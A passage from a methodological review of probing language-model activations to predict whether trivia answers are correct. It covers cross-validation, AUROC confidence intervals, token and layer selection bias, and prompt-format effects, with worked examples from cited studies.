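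Standardising also changes the difference-of-means probe. It has the same effect as dividing the probe's weight on each original activation by that activation's variance. This adjusts for how noisy each activation is, but not for noise that activations share. Two papers that both report a "difference-of-means" AUROC may therefore have used different probes.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of combinations that capture most of the variation. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) keep enough components to account for 95% of the variance, which leaves 97 to 184. They fit the PCA on the training portion only, so the test questions don't affect which components the probe can use. PCA reduces overfitting, but it doesn't use the labels. If correctness depends on a direction with little variance, PCA may discard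 that direction before the probe is trained.

Researchers usually choose the penalty strength, *α*, by trying several values. Published values are hard to compare because some software takes *C* = 1/(*αn*) instead of *α*, where *n* is the number of training questions. Setting *C* = 0.1 gives *α* = 0.025 with 400 training questions but about 0.001 with 9,000.

### Why the test questions must be new

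A linear probe in *d* dimensions has *d* weights and a constant. If we have *d* + 1 training questions and require a score of exactly +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each incorrect one, we get *d* + 1 linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any labelling if the activation vectors are in general position, meaning that no equation depends on the others.

With 500 questions and 4,096 dimensions, there are 500 equations and 4,097 unknowns, so some probe will always separate the training questions perfectly, even if the labels are random. A training AUROC of 1 is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about correctness.

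PCA reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. Roy and colleagues train on 400 questions at a time. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem implies that a linear probe with 184 components could perfectly separate about 7% of all possible labellings of those questions, and one with 97 components practically none. Even when perfect separation is impossible, a probe can fit much of the noise in its training data. We can measure how much of the pattern is real only on questions that played no part in the fitting.

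### Checks with random labels

A simple check is to shuffle the labels among the questions and repeat the entire procedure. The held-out AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is well above that, information has leaked from the test questions into training. One shuffle is not enough, because the result varies by chance. With 219 correct and 281 incorrect answers, the AUROC of a score unrelated to correctness has a standard deviation of about 0.026, so a single value of 0.54 could be due to chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small models trained on artificial sequences, uses ten shuffles for each of three training runs.

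Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a stricter check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied whether the activations of ELMo, an earlier text model, encode parts of speech such as noun and verb. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model could not have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

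| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but more than 20 points better at memorising random ones. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely reduced its performance on the real task and made it much more selective. A suitable penalty on the weights also helped. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, did not help consistently.

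Probes could learn the random tags because the same words appeared in training and testing. A trivia question normally appears only once, so a probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that carries over to new questions. A closer equivalent for trivia would assign a random label to each topic or answer type and measure how well a probe predicts that label on new questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas did something similar by assigning a random label to each position in the reasoning text. Their control probe averaged an AUROC of 0.615 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.836 for the real probe. Position was therefore readable from the activations, but it could not account for most of the real probe's performance.

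*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity for assuming that a probe's success on random labels depends only on the probe. The control score also depends on the activations, because some make it easier than others to extract which word the model is reading. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule then scores worse, even if its final accuracy is high.

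### Cross-validation

Setting aside one test set wastes data when labels are scarce. In five-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the questions into five parts, trains a probe on four, and uses it to score the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score from a probe that was not trained on it.

Tuning the probe's penalty requires a further split of the data. If the experimenter tries eight penalties and reports the best test AUROC, part of that result is luck, because the experimenter used the test questions to choose the penalty. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the penalty using only the training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas hold out one of five folds, then train on three of the other four and validate on the fourth, rotating until they have validated on each of the four. They do this for eight penalties, which takes 32 fits, then refit the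 probe with the best penalty on all four folds and score it on the held-out fold. The same argument applies to choosing the best layer, which also has its own biases.

When a study samples several answers per question, all the samples for a given question must go into the same fold. A pre-answer probe reads the same activation for every sample of a question, so if 24 of 30 samples are in the training set and 6 are in the test set, the test set contains exact copies of training activations. A flexible probe can then score well by memorising each question's success rate, without learning anything that transfers to new questions. Post-answer activations differ between samples, but the samples share the question and often the answer, so they must also stay in one fold. Near-duplicate questions should be kept together too.

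#### Averaging folds or pooling scores

Cross-validation yields five sets of scores, and there are two common ways to turn them into one AUROC. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compute an AUROC for each fold and average them. Ashuach and colleagues pool the scores from all folds and compute one AUROC.

The two can disagree because each fold has its own probe, and nothing forces the probes to use the same scale. In this invented example, both probes order their own questions perfectly:

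| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Fold 2 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

The average of the per-fold AUROCs is 1. After pooling, the correct answers in fold 2 score lower than the incorrect ones in fold 1, so 4 of the 16 pairs are in the wrong order. This error comes from a difference between the two probes rather than from the activations.

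Uneven folds cause a related bias. If one fold happens to have a larger share of correct answers than the others, a logistic probe trained on the other folds gives it lower probabilities. This can push the pooled AUROC of a useless probe below 0.5. Stratified folds, which have nearly the same share of correct answers, largely prevent this.

Averaging AUROC across folds avoids the problem of scale, but every fold needs enough cases of both classes. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compares methods for detecting wrong answers from small models. One of its models answered only 5 of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly. With ten folds, at least five would contain no correct answers, so their AUROC would be undefined. With a few hundred cases of each class and stratified folds, averaging and pooling should agree closely, and a large gap between them is a reason to check the scores fold by fold.

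### The standard error of one AUROC

In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula that estimates the standard error from the AUROC and the class sizes alone. Write *A* for the AUROC, *n*₁ for the number of correct answers and *n*₀ for the number of incorrect ones. Then

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*)

*Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

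*Q*₁ estimates the chance that two random correct answers both score above one random incorrect answer. *Q*₂ estimates the chance that one random correct answer scores above two random incorrect ones. The formula needs both because the pairs in an AUROC are not independent, since a single incorrect answer with a very high score can be ranked above many correct ones.

Roy and colleagues provide a realistic case. Pythia-6.9B, a base model, answered 43.8% of 500 TriviaQA questions correctly, which is 219 correct and 281 incorrect, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.660. The calculation is:

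- *A*² = 0.4356, *Q*₁ = 0.4925 and *Q*₂ = 0.5248
- 0.2244 + 218 × 0.0569 + 280 × 0.0892 = 37.6
- 37.6 / (219 × 281) = 0.00061
- SE = √0.00061 = 0.025

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.05, on each side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.61 to 0.71. The AUROC is clearly above the chance level of 0.5, but how far above is uncertain.

Even this interval is probably too narrow. The formula treats the probe as fixed, although different training questions would have produced different weights. It also doesn't account for Roy and colleagues reporting the best layer and token position. Finally, it assumes that the cases are independent. If a study samples 30 answers to each of 500 questions, treating them as 15,000 independent cases could make the interval up to five times too narrow.

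### Comparing two scores on the same questions

Suppose two probes have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.025. If they come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.035, and a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. If they come from the same questions, their errors usually move together, because an unusual question tends to affect both. With a correlation *r* between the two estimates,

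SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* SE₁ SE₂)

A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.022, and the gap of 0.05 is then just over two standard errors.

The paired bootstrap takes account of this correlation without having to estimate it separately:

1. Start with the held-out scores of both probes on the same 500 questions.
2. Draw 500 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
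3. Compute both AUROCs on the drawn questions and record the difference.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Each draw has to select whole questions, along with all the sampled answers to each. The draws also have to come after cross-validation, because otherwise copies of one question can end up in both training and testing.

DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988, reaches a similar result without resampling. It gives each correct answer the share of incorrect answers it outscores, and each incorrect answer the share of correct answers that outscore it. The mean of either set of shares is the AUROC, and their variances give the standard error:

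SE² = (variance over correct answers) / *n*₁ + (variance over incorrect answers) / *n*₀

In the first worked AUROC example, which uses six invented scores, the correct answers have shares of 1, 0.83 and 0.67, and the incorrect ones have shares of 0.5, 1 and 1. The AUROC is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.19, so six answers are far too few for a precise estimate. The test compares two probes by subtracting one probe's share from the other's for each answer and putting the variances of these differences into the same formula.

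DeLong's test requires both scores to predict the same labels, as when two probes predict whether one model's answers are correct. A base model and its instruction-tuned version get different questions right, so their labels differ. The paired bootstrap still works because it resamples questions, keeping both models' scores and labels for each one.

Published comparisons often use weaker methods, such as checking whether two intervals overlap. *Does the Ranking Hold?* reports an AUROC of 0.836 (interval 0.746 to 0.908) for a simple word-overlap method and 0.691 (interval 0.499 to 0.859) for semantic entropy, and calls the two statistically tied because the intervals overlap. But two intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly above zero, so the overlap doesn't establish whether the methods differ.

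Ashuach and colleagues use paired t-tests on the AUROCs of the folds, as do Roy and colleagues. These tests assume independent folds, but with ten folds any two probes share eight-ninths of their training data, which can make the p-values too small. Roy and colleagues also tested seven models for a change in AUROC between the end of the prompt and a point four tokens into the answer. None of the seven results is significant after a Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The smallest was 0.012, which Roy and colleagues incorrectly say would remain significant.

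### How many questions, and how balanced

The table gives the half-width of a 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80, from the Hanley–McNeil formula.

| Test questions | Half answered correctly | 10% answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.12 |
| 500 | ±0.04 | ±0.08 |
| 2,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.04 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.02 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many questions. A few hundred are enough to show that a signal exists, but detecting a small difference between probes takes thousands. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC difference of 0.02 between two probes near 0.80, an experimenter needs about 3,100 evenly balanced questions if both probes are tested on the same questions and their estimates have a correlation of 0.6. If each probe is tested on a separate set, each set needs about 7,700 questions.

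Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a difference-of-means probe can be trained on fewer questions than these tests need. Logistic regression on thousands of dimensions may keep improving as the training set grows, so a low AUROC after training on 400 questions could be due to too little data rather than a weak signal.

Class balance does not shift the AUROC, because each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer regardless of how common each class is. Deleting half of the incorrect answers at random, for example, leaves the expected value unchanged. Imbalance does widen the confidence interval, because the smaller class limits the precision. With 50 correct and 450 incorrect answers, all 22,500 pairs depend on the same 50 correct answers.

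When one class has very few cases, even the confidence interval becomes unreliable. The word-overlap method in *Does the Ranking Hold?* has 12 correct answers and 188 incorrect ones, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval 0.29 wide. Swapping which class counts as positive leaves the AUROC unchanged but narrows the interval to 0.17, because the formula assumes a particular shape for the scores of each class. In the Pythia example, the same swap changes the standard error by less than 0.001.

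Class imbalance can still affect how the probe is fitted. Mehrafarin and Konstas discard cases from the larger class until the training set is balanced, and Ashuach and colleagues give the rarer class more weight. Both leave the test set unchanged, since discarding test cases would only widen the confidence interval.

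## Which token and which layer are read

In a model with 32 layers, a 20-token question and a 10-token answer give 990 activations, counting the embedding that enters the first layer at each token. Reading a different token can change a TriviaQA AUROC by more than ten points. The choice of layer matters less from about the middle of the model onwards, but picking the layer using the test questions inflates the score.

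### The exact answer token

Orgad and colleagues ran the main comparison of tokens on two base models, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, and an instruction-tuned version of each. TriviaQA was one of their ten datasets, with 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. To imitate ordinary use, they gave the models no solved examples, added at most a short instruction, and let them answer at any length with greedy decoding.

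They dropped refusals and marked an answer correct if an accepted name appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They checked this version of substring matching by hand. The probe was a logistic regression with a standard library's default settings, trained on the output of a layer's multilayer perceptron, which, like attention, adds to the residual stream. Early tests had found no significant difference between using this output and using the residual stream. For each token position, they chose the layer using a fifth of the training questions, which they did not use to fit the probe.

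In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". A name can span several tokens, so they tried the first and last of them and the tokens on either side. The last token of the name beat the first token and the one before it. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Token read | Mistral-7b, base | Llama-3-8b, base | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama-3-8b-instruct |
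|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Token after the exact answer | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Last generated token | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Reading activations at the exact answer instead of at the end of the question adds 6 to 10 points in every model. The advantage over the last generated token varies much more between models. It is 14 points for the tuned Mistral, a figure people often quote, but only 1 point for its base version.

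Answer length probably explains most of this difference. By the end of a long response, the model may have stated several more facts after the one the question asked for. The base Mistral seems to have written little beyond the answer. Results for a simpler score, the lowest raw output value (logit) among the generated tokens, are consistent with this. Limiting that score to the exact answer left its AUROC at 0.80 for the base model but raised it from 0.63 to 0.75 for the tuned one.

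At the end of the question, the tuned models scored 2 and 4 points higher than their base versions. Orgad and colleagues used different prompts for the two kinds of model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. On questions about who played a part in a film, both base models scored slightly higher at the last generated token than at the exact answer (0.79 against 0.78 for Mistral and 0.82 against 0.80 for Llama).

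Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose between answers to the same question, which a pre-answer probe cannot do. They sampled 30 answers per question from the tuned Mistral and kept the one with the highest probe score. Accuracy barely changed on TriviaQA questions that the model mostly got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups where the model mostly gave a wrong answer or alternated between a right and a wrong one. Part of that gain comes from how the questions were grouped. If one wrong answer dominates the samples, greedy decoding and majority voting will nearly always choose it, so even a random pick can do better.

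### Finding the answer in the response

A program has to locate the exact answer before a probe can read it. Orgad and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Search the response for an accepted answer, and use it if it is there.
2. Otherwise, give the question and response to Mistral-7b-instruct and ask it to copy out the short answer.
3. Check that the copied text really occurs in the response, and try up to five times.
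4. Discard the question if no valid answer emerges.

In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, each model successfully extracted answers from its own output 95% to 99% of the time. The direct drawbacks are small, because extraction adds a model call for only some responses and loses a few percent of the questions.

Nearly all the lost questions are ones the model got wrong, because a response that contains an accepted name never reaches the second step. Orgad and colleagues discard them on purpose, because a probe could otherwise learn that a missing name means a wrong answer. The resulting AUROC therefore excludes wrong answers in which the program could not find a definite name.

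The method of locating the answer also depends on whether the answer is correct. String search finds the correct answers, and a language model finds most of the wrong ones. Suppose the string search stops at "Hartford", while the language model copies out "Bridgeport, Connecticut". The probe then reads a city for the correct answer and a state for the wrong one, and it could learn that difference instead of correctness. There is a limit to how much this can matter for the base Mistral, because a probe on the last generated token needs no search and still reaches 0.83. The problem could be larger in models that write long responses. Using the same extraction method for every response would remove it, and a working error detector would have to do that anyway because it has no accepted answer to search for.

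Base models given solved examples in the prompt mostly avoid this problem, because cutting the output at the line break usually leaves only the exact answer.

### Other positions in the answer

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, compared several detectors on short answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which they told to give only the final answer. They trained the detectors on 30,000 questions that require combining facts, then tested them on 1,277 TriviaQA questions without further training. Their version of Orgad and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.828. A classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's reached 0.814 when it read the last token and 0.843 when it read an average over tokens.

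The differences between these scores are small relative to their standard errors, which are each about 0.011, so their order could easily change with another set of questions. For short answers, averaging over the tokens seems a reasonable alternative to searching for the exact token.

Liu, Tang and Tung also removed parts of the input and retrained their own detector, which combines activations with token probabilities and attention patterns. When the model answered from memory, removing the answer tokens lowered the AUROC by about 0.01, and removing the question tokens lowered it by at most 0.006. The answer tokens mattered more, and they conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer, but the detector did nearly as well without those tokens. Some information about the answer may have remained, because the detector also uses the attention from the answer to each question token.

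Papers sometimes describe a position in words that fit two different tokens. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports using the activations of the "first output token". This could mean the activation that produces the first output token, which sits at the last token of the prompt, so a probe on it is a pre-answer probe. It could also mean the activation at the first output token itself, one position later, when the model has read that token back in. For a one-token answer such as "Paris", the later activation is computed from the whole answer, while the earlier one is computed before the model has read any of it.

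Their classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. At the best layer for each of six instruction-tuned models, it classified 68% to 79% of TriviaQA answers correctly. Always guessing the more common class would have been right for 57% to 74%. Readers can't compare these accuracies with other pre-answer or post-answer results until they know which of the two activations the classifier used.

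### A signal from the question and a signal from the answer

An activation read after the answer can predict correctness for at least two reasons. It may reflect how well the answer fits the question, or something about the answer alone, such as a vague or improbable name. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, testing 12 models on TriviaQA and three similar datasets. Six were base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four were instruction-tuned, and two were built for step-by-step reasoning.

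The main experiment blocked attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", at every layer up to the one the probe read. Cases where this changed the probe's classification of the answer are called *question-anchored*, and cases where it didn't are called *answer-anchored*.

The probe's output shifted a lot in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the answer-anchored ones. This is partly by definition, because Luo and colleagues grouped the cases by whether the probe's prediction changed. A control gives better evidence that the prediction depended on the key words in particular, because blocking randomly chosen words of the question had a negligible effect.

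Two further interventions tested the same groups. The first replaced the subject of correctly answered questions with one from another question, which should make the answer look wrong. The probe's verdict changed much more often in question-anchored cases. The second deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases and stayed almost the same in the others. All these interventions damage or remove the question, so they are not fully independent tests. Even so, the similar results across 12 models suggest that the split is more than a side effect of blocking attention.

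Question-anchored cases also had higher accuracy and involved more popular people, places and things. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal comes through the question when the model has the relevant knowledge and from patterns in the answer when it does not.

Their definition could produce part of this link by itself. Suppose that blocking the question tends to push the probe towards "incorrect". The question-anchored group, whose classification changes, would then consist mainly of answers the probe had originally classified as correct. If the probe performs better than chance, these answers would be more accurate than the rest. Comparing only answers with the same original classification would test this explanation.

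If the split is real, two models can reach the same post-answer AUROC with different mixtures of the two signals. A probe that relies on the answer alone might recognise a typical wrong answer without any information about whether it fits the question. A pre-answer probe has access only to the question, so it cannot use the answer-anchored signal.

### How the score changes with depth

A *layer sweep* shows how the signal varies with depth. The experimenter records the same token's activation at every layer, fits a separate probe to each layer with the same training questions, and plots the held-out AUROC against depth. The curve is usually low in the early layers, rises, and levels off around the middle, and it may dip slightly at the end.

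A pre-answer probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at the embedding layer if every prompt ends with the same token, such as the colon in "Answer:", because that token's embedding is identical for every question and all pairs are ties. Later layers do better only because attention brings in information from the question. An embedding score above 0.5 points to a mistake, or to prompts that don't all end in the same token. GPT-2 is an exception because it adds a position vector to each token's embedding, which reveals the length of the prompt. A post-answer probe can more easily score above 0.5 at the embedding, since some words are more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

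*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested candidate-answer probes across the layers of three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were quantised, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision (4 bits each) to save memory. The datasets did not include TriviaQA, so how the scores change across layers is more relevant here than how high they are. The table gives the highest AUROC of a linear probe and the layer where it occurred.

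| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Mistral-7B, 32 layers | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.914 at layer 13 | 0.904 at layer 16 | 0.915 at layer 19 |
| HaluEval-QA (questions with a supporting text) | 0.998 at layer 15 | 0.998 at layer 18 | 0.997 at layer 19 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 at layer 17 | 0.960 at layer 14 | 0.921 at layer 20 |
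| Synthetic true and false statements | 1.00 at layer 32 | 0.998 at layer 18 | 1.00 at layer 17 |

On the synthetic statements, Llama peaks at its final layer, but Aiersilan notes that several late layers reach 1.000, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Qwen is similar on HaluEval-QA, where the linear probe peaks at layer 19 with 0.997 and a small neural probe peaks at layer 25 with 0.998. When the curve is this flat, the location of the peak is weak evidence of where the signal is strongest.

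Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, provide values for TriviaQA. Their detectors are neural networks with 3 to 37 million parameters instead of linear probes. They used either the question's tokens alone or the answer's tokens as well, and reported the best-performing layer in each case:

| Model | Question only | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.821 | 0.890 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.873 | 0.940 |
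| Gemma-3-4b-it | 0.839 | 0.888 |

Including the answer adds 5 to 7 points, close to the gain that Orgad and colleagues found between the end of the question and the exact answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues also found that intermediate layers did better than the final one. They suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because it isn't needed to predict the next token. Their result fits this explanation, but the information may instead remain in a form that is harder for a detector to extract.

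Bhatnagar and colleagues labelled 85.7% of Qwen's TriviaQA answers correct, while *LLM Microscope* reports 55.8% for what appears to be the same model. The difference is unexplained. Both papers used GPT-4o to mark the answers, and sampling error can't account for a gap of 30 points, so the prompts, the questions or the marking instructions must have differed. The AUROCs in the two papers probably differ for the same reasons.

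### Why "layer 20" is not the same place in every model

Relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, is a fairer way to compare positions across models than the layer number alone. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through a 32-layer model and 71% of the way through a 28-layer one. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, it is only 25% of the way through, where the separation between correct and incorrect answers may still be rising. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so it has no layer 20.

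Matching layers by relative depth doesn't fully align different models. On the three natural-language datasets in Aiersilan's study, linear and neural probes performed best at 41% to 56% of the depth of Llama and Mistral, but at 68% to 89% of the depth of Qwen. Training determines what each layer does, so layers at the same relative depth can differ in function between models. The problem is smaller when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, because they have the same number of layers and the tuned version started from the base model's weights.

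Layer numbers can cause minor confusion because programs count differently. If the embedding is layer 0, layer 15 is the output of the fifteenth layer. Some programs instead number the first layer after the embedding 0, which makes "layer 15" the output of the sixteenth. A shift of one layer rarely changes the AUROC much on the flat part of the curve, but it can matter when reproducing an exact result.

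### The best of 33 layers

Choosing the layer with the highest test AUROC inflates that AUROC in the same way as choosing the best penalty on the test questions. Suppose a sweep covers the embedding and 32 layers, all with the same true AUROC. If the 33 estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will exceed the true AUROC by an average of 2.08 standard errors.

The errors are not independent in practice. All the layers face the same test questions, and neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Chance errors that raise or lower every layer's score together don't affect which layer wins, so only the remaining errors cause bias. If every pair of layers has a correlation of *r*, then

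expected bias = 2.08 × √(1 − *r*) × SE

The next table applies this to layers with a true AUROC of 0.80 and equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

| Test questions | Standard error | Bias if layers are independent | Bias if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

Real sweeps are probably closer to the last column, at least among layers near the peak. The bias also shrinks when fewer layers are close to the best. If only 16 layers share the highest true AUROC and the rest are clearly worse, the factor falls from 2.08 to 1.77. Choosing the token as well increases the bias. Four positions at 33 depths make 132 candidates, which raises the factor to 2.6.

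Aiersilan's experiment shows how large the problem can be. It used 80 of the 400 items in each dataset for testing. For Llama's best score on TruthfulQA, 0.914, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.033. The expected bias is about 0.02 if the layers have a correlation of 0.9 and 0.07 if they are independent.

Aiersilan trained each probe three times from different random starting points, and the neural probe's scores near this peak had a standard deviation below 0.005. The estimate could still be imprecise. If all three runs used the same 80 test items, as the small spread suggests, an unusually easy set would have raised all three scores together.

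Choosing the best layer can make a signal appear where there is none. With 500 evenly balanced questions and activations that contain no information about correctness, the best of 33 independent layers would have an AUROC of about 0.55 on average. A check with shuffled labels therefore has to repeat the whole sweep and record the best layer each time. Shuffling the labels only at the layer already chosen would give about 0.50 and make 0.55 look like a real effect.

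Choosing the layer on the test questions can also make comparisons with other methods unfair. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare their detector with semantic entropy, which has no layer to choose, so if they chose their layer this way, only their detector benefited. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the question-only detector leads semantic entropy by 0.9 points, which selection alone might explain. For Qwen it leads by 8.8 points, far too much for selection to explain unless the test set was very small.

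### Choosing a layer without the bias

Choosing the layer along with the penalty in nested cross-validation removes the bias. With 33 depths, 8 penalties and 4 inner splits for each of 5 outer folds, this takes 5,280 fits. The language model needs to run only once, because the experimenter can store its activations.

The selected layer may differ between folds, so the score measures the whole procedure, including layer selection, rather than any one layer. With few validation questions, the procedure will sometimes select a layer that isn't the best, which makes the score slightly too low.

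The layer can also be chosen on a separate validation set. Orgad and colleagues did this for each token position. Liu, Tang and Tung chose layer 17 of Qwen3.5-9B using validation questions from other datasets, so TriviaQA did not influence the choice.

Another solution is to fix the relative depth before looking at any results. This requires no validation data, but the same rule may suit some models better than others. A rule of 60%, for example, selects layer 19 in a 32-layer model and layer 17 in a 28-layer one. In Aiersilan's models, that is just after the range of peaks for Llama and Mistral and just before the range for Qwen. This should matter little if the curves are flat there. When Bhatnagar and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one dataset worked on another, they used a fixed layer, 19 of 28 in Qwen, because tuning the layer on the new dataset would have defeated the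 purpose of the test.

Fixing the layer depth avoids selection bias only if the experimenter chose it before seeing results. If the depth comes from an earlier sweep of the same model on the same TriviaQA questions, the new measurement still has some of that sweep's bias.

Averaging the AUROC over all layers also avoids choosing a layer, but the average partly measures how early the signal becomes readable. In an invented example, two 32-layer models have AUROCs that rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 and then stay there. One reaches 0.8 at layer 8 and the other at layer 16, so their averages are about 0.76 and 0.73, although their best layers are equally good. Averaging only over the second half of the layers would give 0.80 for both, but a model with a later rise would still score lower.

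Nested selection is the best of these methods for estimating the strongest signal in one model when there are enough questions. A fixed depth is more practical with a few hundred questions, and is also a useful second measurement when comparing models. Publishing the whole curve takes almost no extra work and lets readers see whether a difference between two models holds at most depths or only at the chosen layers.

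### A pre-answer probe that scored below chance

An independent researcher's forum post reports an AUROC of 0.462 for a pre-answer probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, slightly worse than guessing. A different probe, using activations from the start of the answer, reached 0.95. The post attributes the low score to the model not having selected an answer by the end of the prompt, which leaves nothing to detect. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 0.77 that Orgad and colleagues found at the end of the question for Llama-3-8b-instruct, a closely related model.

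The set-up suggests other explanations for the failure. The failed probe used all the layers at once, about 131,000 numbers per question in this model. The main experiment had only 2,559 samples, and if the failed probe used a similar number, it could easily have overfitted. The successful probe used one layer and a strong penalty on the weights.

The questions also came from four datasets, including TriviaQA. If the model answers one dataset more accurately than another, a probe can do well in training by recognising which dataset a question comes from. This helps little or not at all when the test questions all come from a single new dataset, and the AUROC can fall below 0.5 if the features that mark an easy dataset in training are more common among the harder test questions. The researcher describes this failure in another of the post's experiments, where a probe had learned to tell the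 datasets apart and scored below chance within one of them.

The result may be due to chance, since with about 500 test questions, 0.462 is only 1.5 standard errors below 0.5. Testing one probe per layer at the end of the prompt, with separate scores for each dataset, would show whether the signal is missing.

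## How the prompt format changes the result

An experimenter can put the same trivia question to a model as a bare question, a line to complete, a multiple-choice item or a chat message. Changing the format can change a probe's AUROC because the model may give a different answer, which changes the label, and because the activation changes even when the answer stays the same.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) give a physics example in which an irrelevant detail changes the model's state but not its answer. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for an object's kinetic energy and included the laboratory's floor area in the prompt. The model correctly answered 36.0 J for floors of 10, 20, 40 and 80 m², but the probability it gave to that answer fell by almost two-thirds between the 10 m² and 80 m² versions.

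### Separating the labels from the activations

To tell the two effects apart, run the model on the same questions in format A and format B, and keep an activation and a label from each run. Then fit and test a new probe for each of the four combinations, using the same folds. These AUROCs are invented:

| | Labels from A | Labels from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations from A** | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| **Activations from B** | 0.78 | 0.76 |

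An ordinary comparison of the two formats uses only the 0.80 and the 0.76, and finds a drop of 0.04. Moving along a row changes only the labels, and moving down a column changes only the activations. Write S(A, B) for the AUROC with activations from A and labels from B. Then

label effect = ½ [S(A, B) − S(A, A)] + ½ [S(B, B) − S(B, A)]

activation effect = ½ [S(B, A) − S(A, A)] + ½ [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

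The two effects always add up to S(B, B) − S(A, A). Here the label effect is −0.04 and the activation effect is 0, so the drop comes entirely from format B's answers being harder to predict.

The matched cells average 0.78 and the mismatched cells 0.76. A gap like this means activations predict the answer given in their own format better than the one given in the other format. If there were no gap, the probe might be using something about the question that is the same in any format. The paired bootstrap can give confidence intervals for both effects and for the gap.

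Keeping only the questions that have the same label in both formats inflates the AUROC, because dropping the disagreements removes much of the randomness in the labels. In the earlier example, the model has an 80% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and even a perfect probe reaches only 0.80. If chance acts independently in each format, the same probe reaches 0.94 on the questions where both answers are right or both are wrong.

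The four-cell design suits pre-answer probes. A post-answer activation follows a specific answer, so pairing it with another answer's label makes no sense. For post-answer probes, the experimenter can instead append the same answer in both formats, which keeps the label the same and turns the test into a candidate-answer measurement.

### What each format does to a base model

| Format | How the prompt ends | What a base model is likely to write next |
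|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The question mark | An answer, a second question or a comment |
| "Q: ... A:" completion | The colon after "A" | An answer of unpredictable length, then more text |
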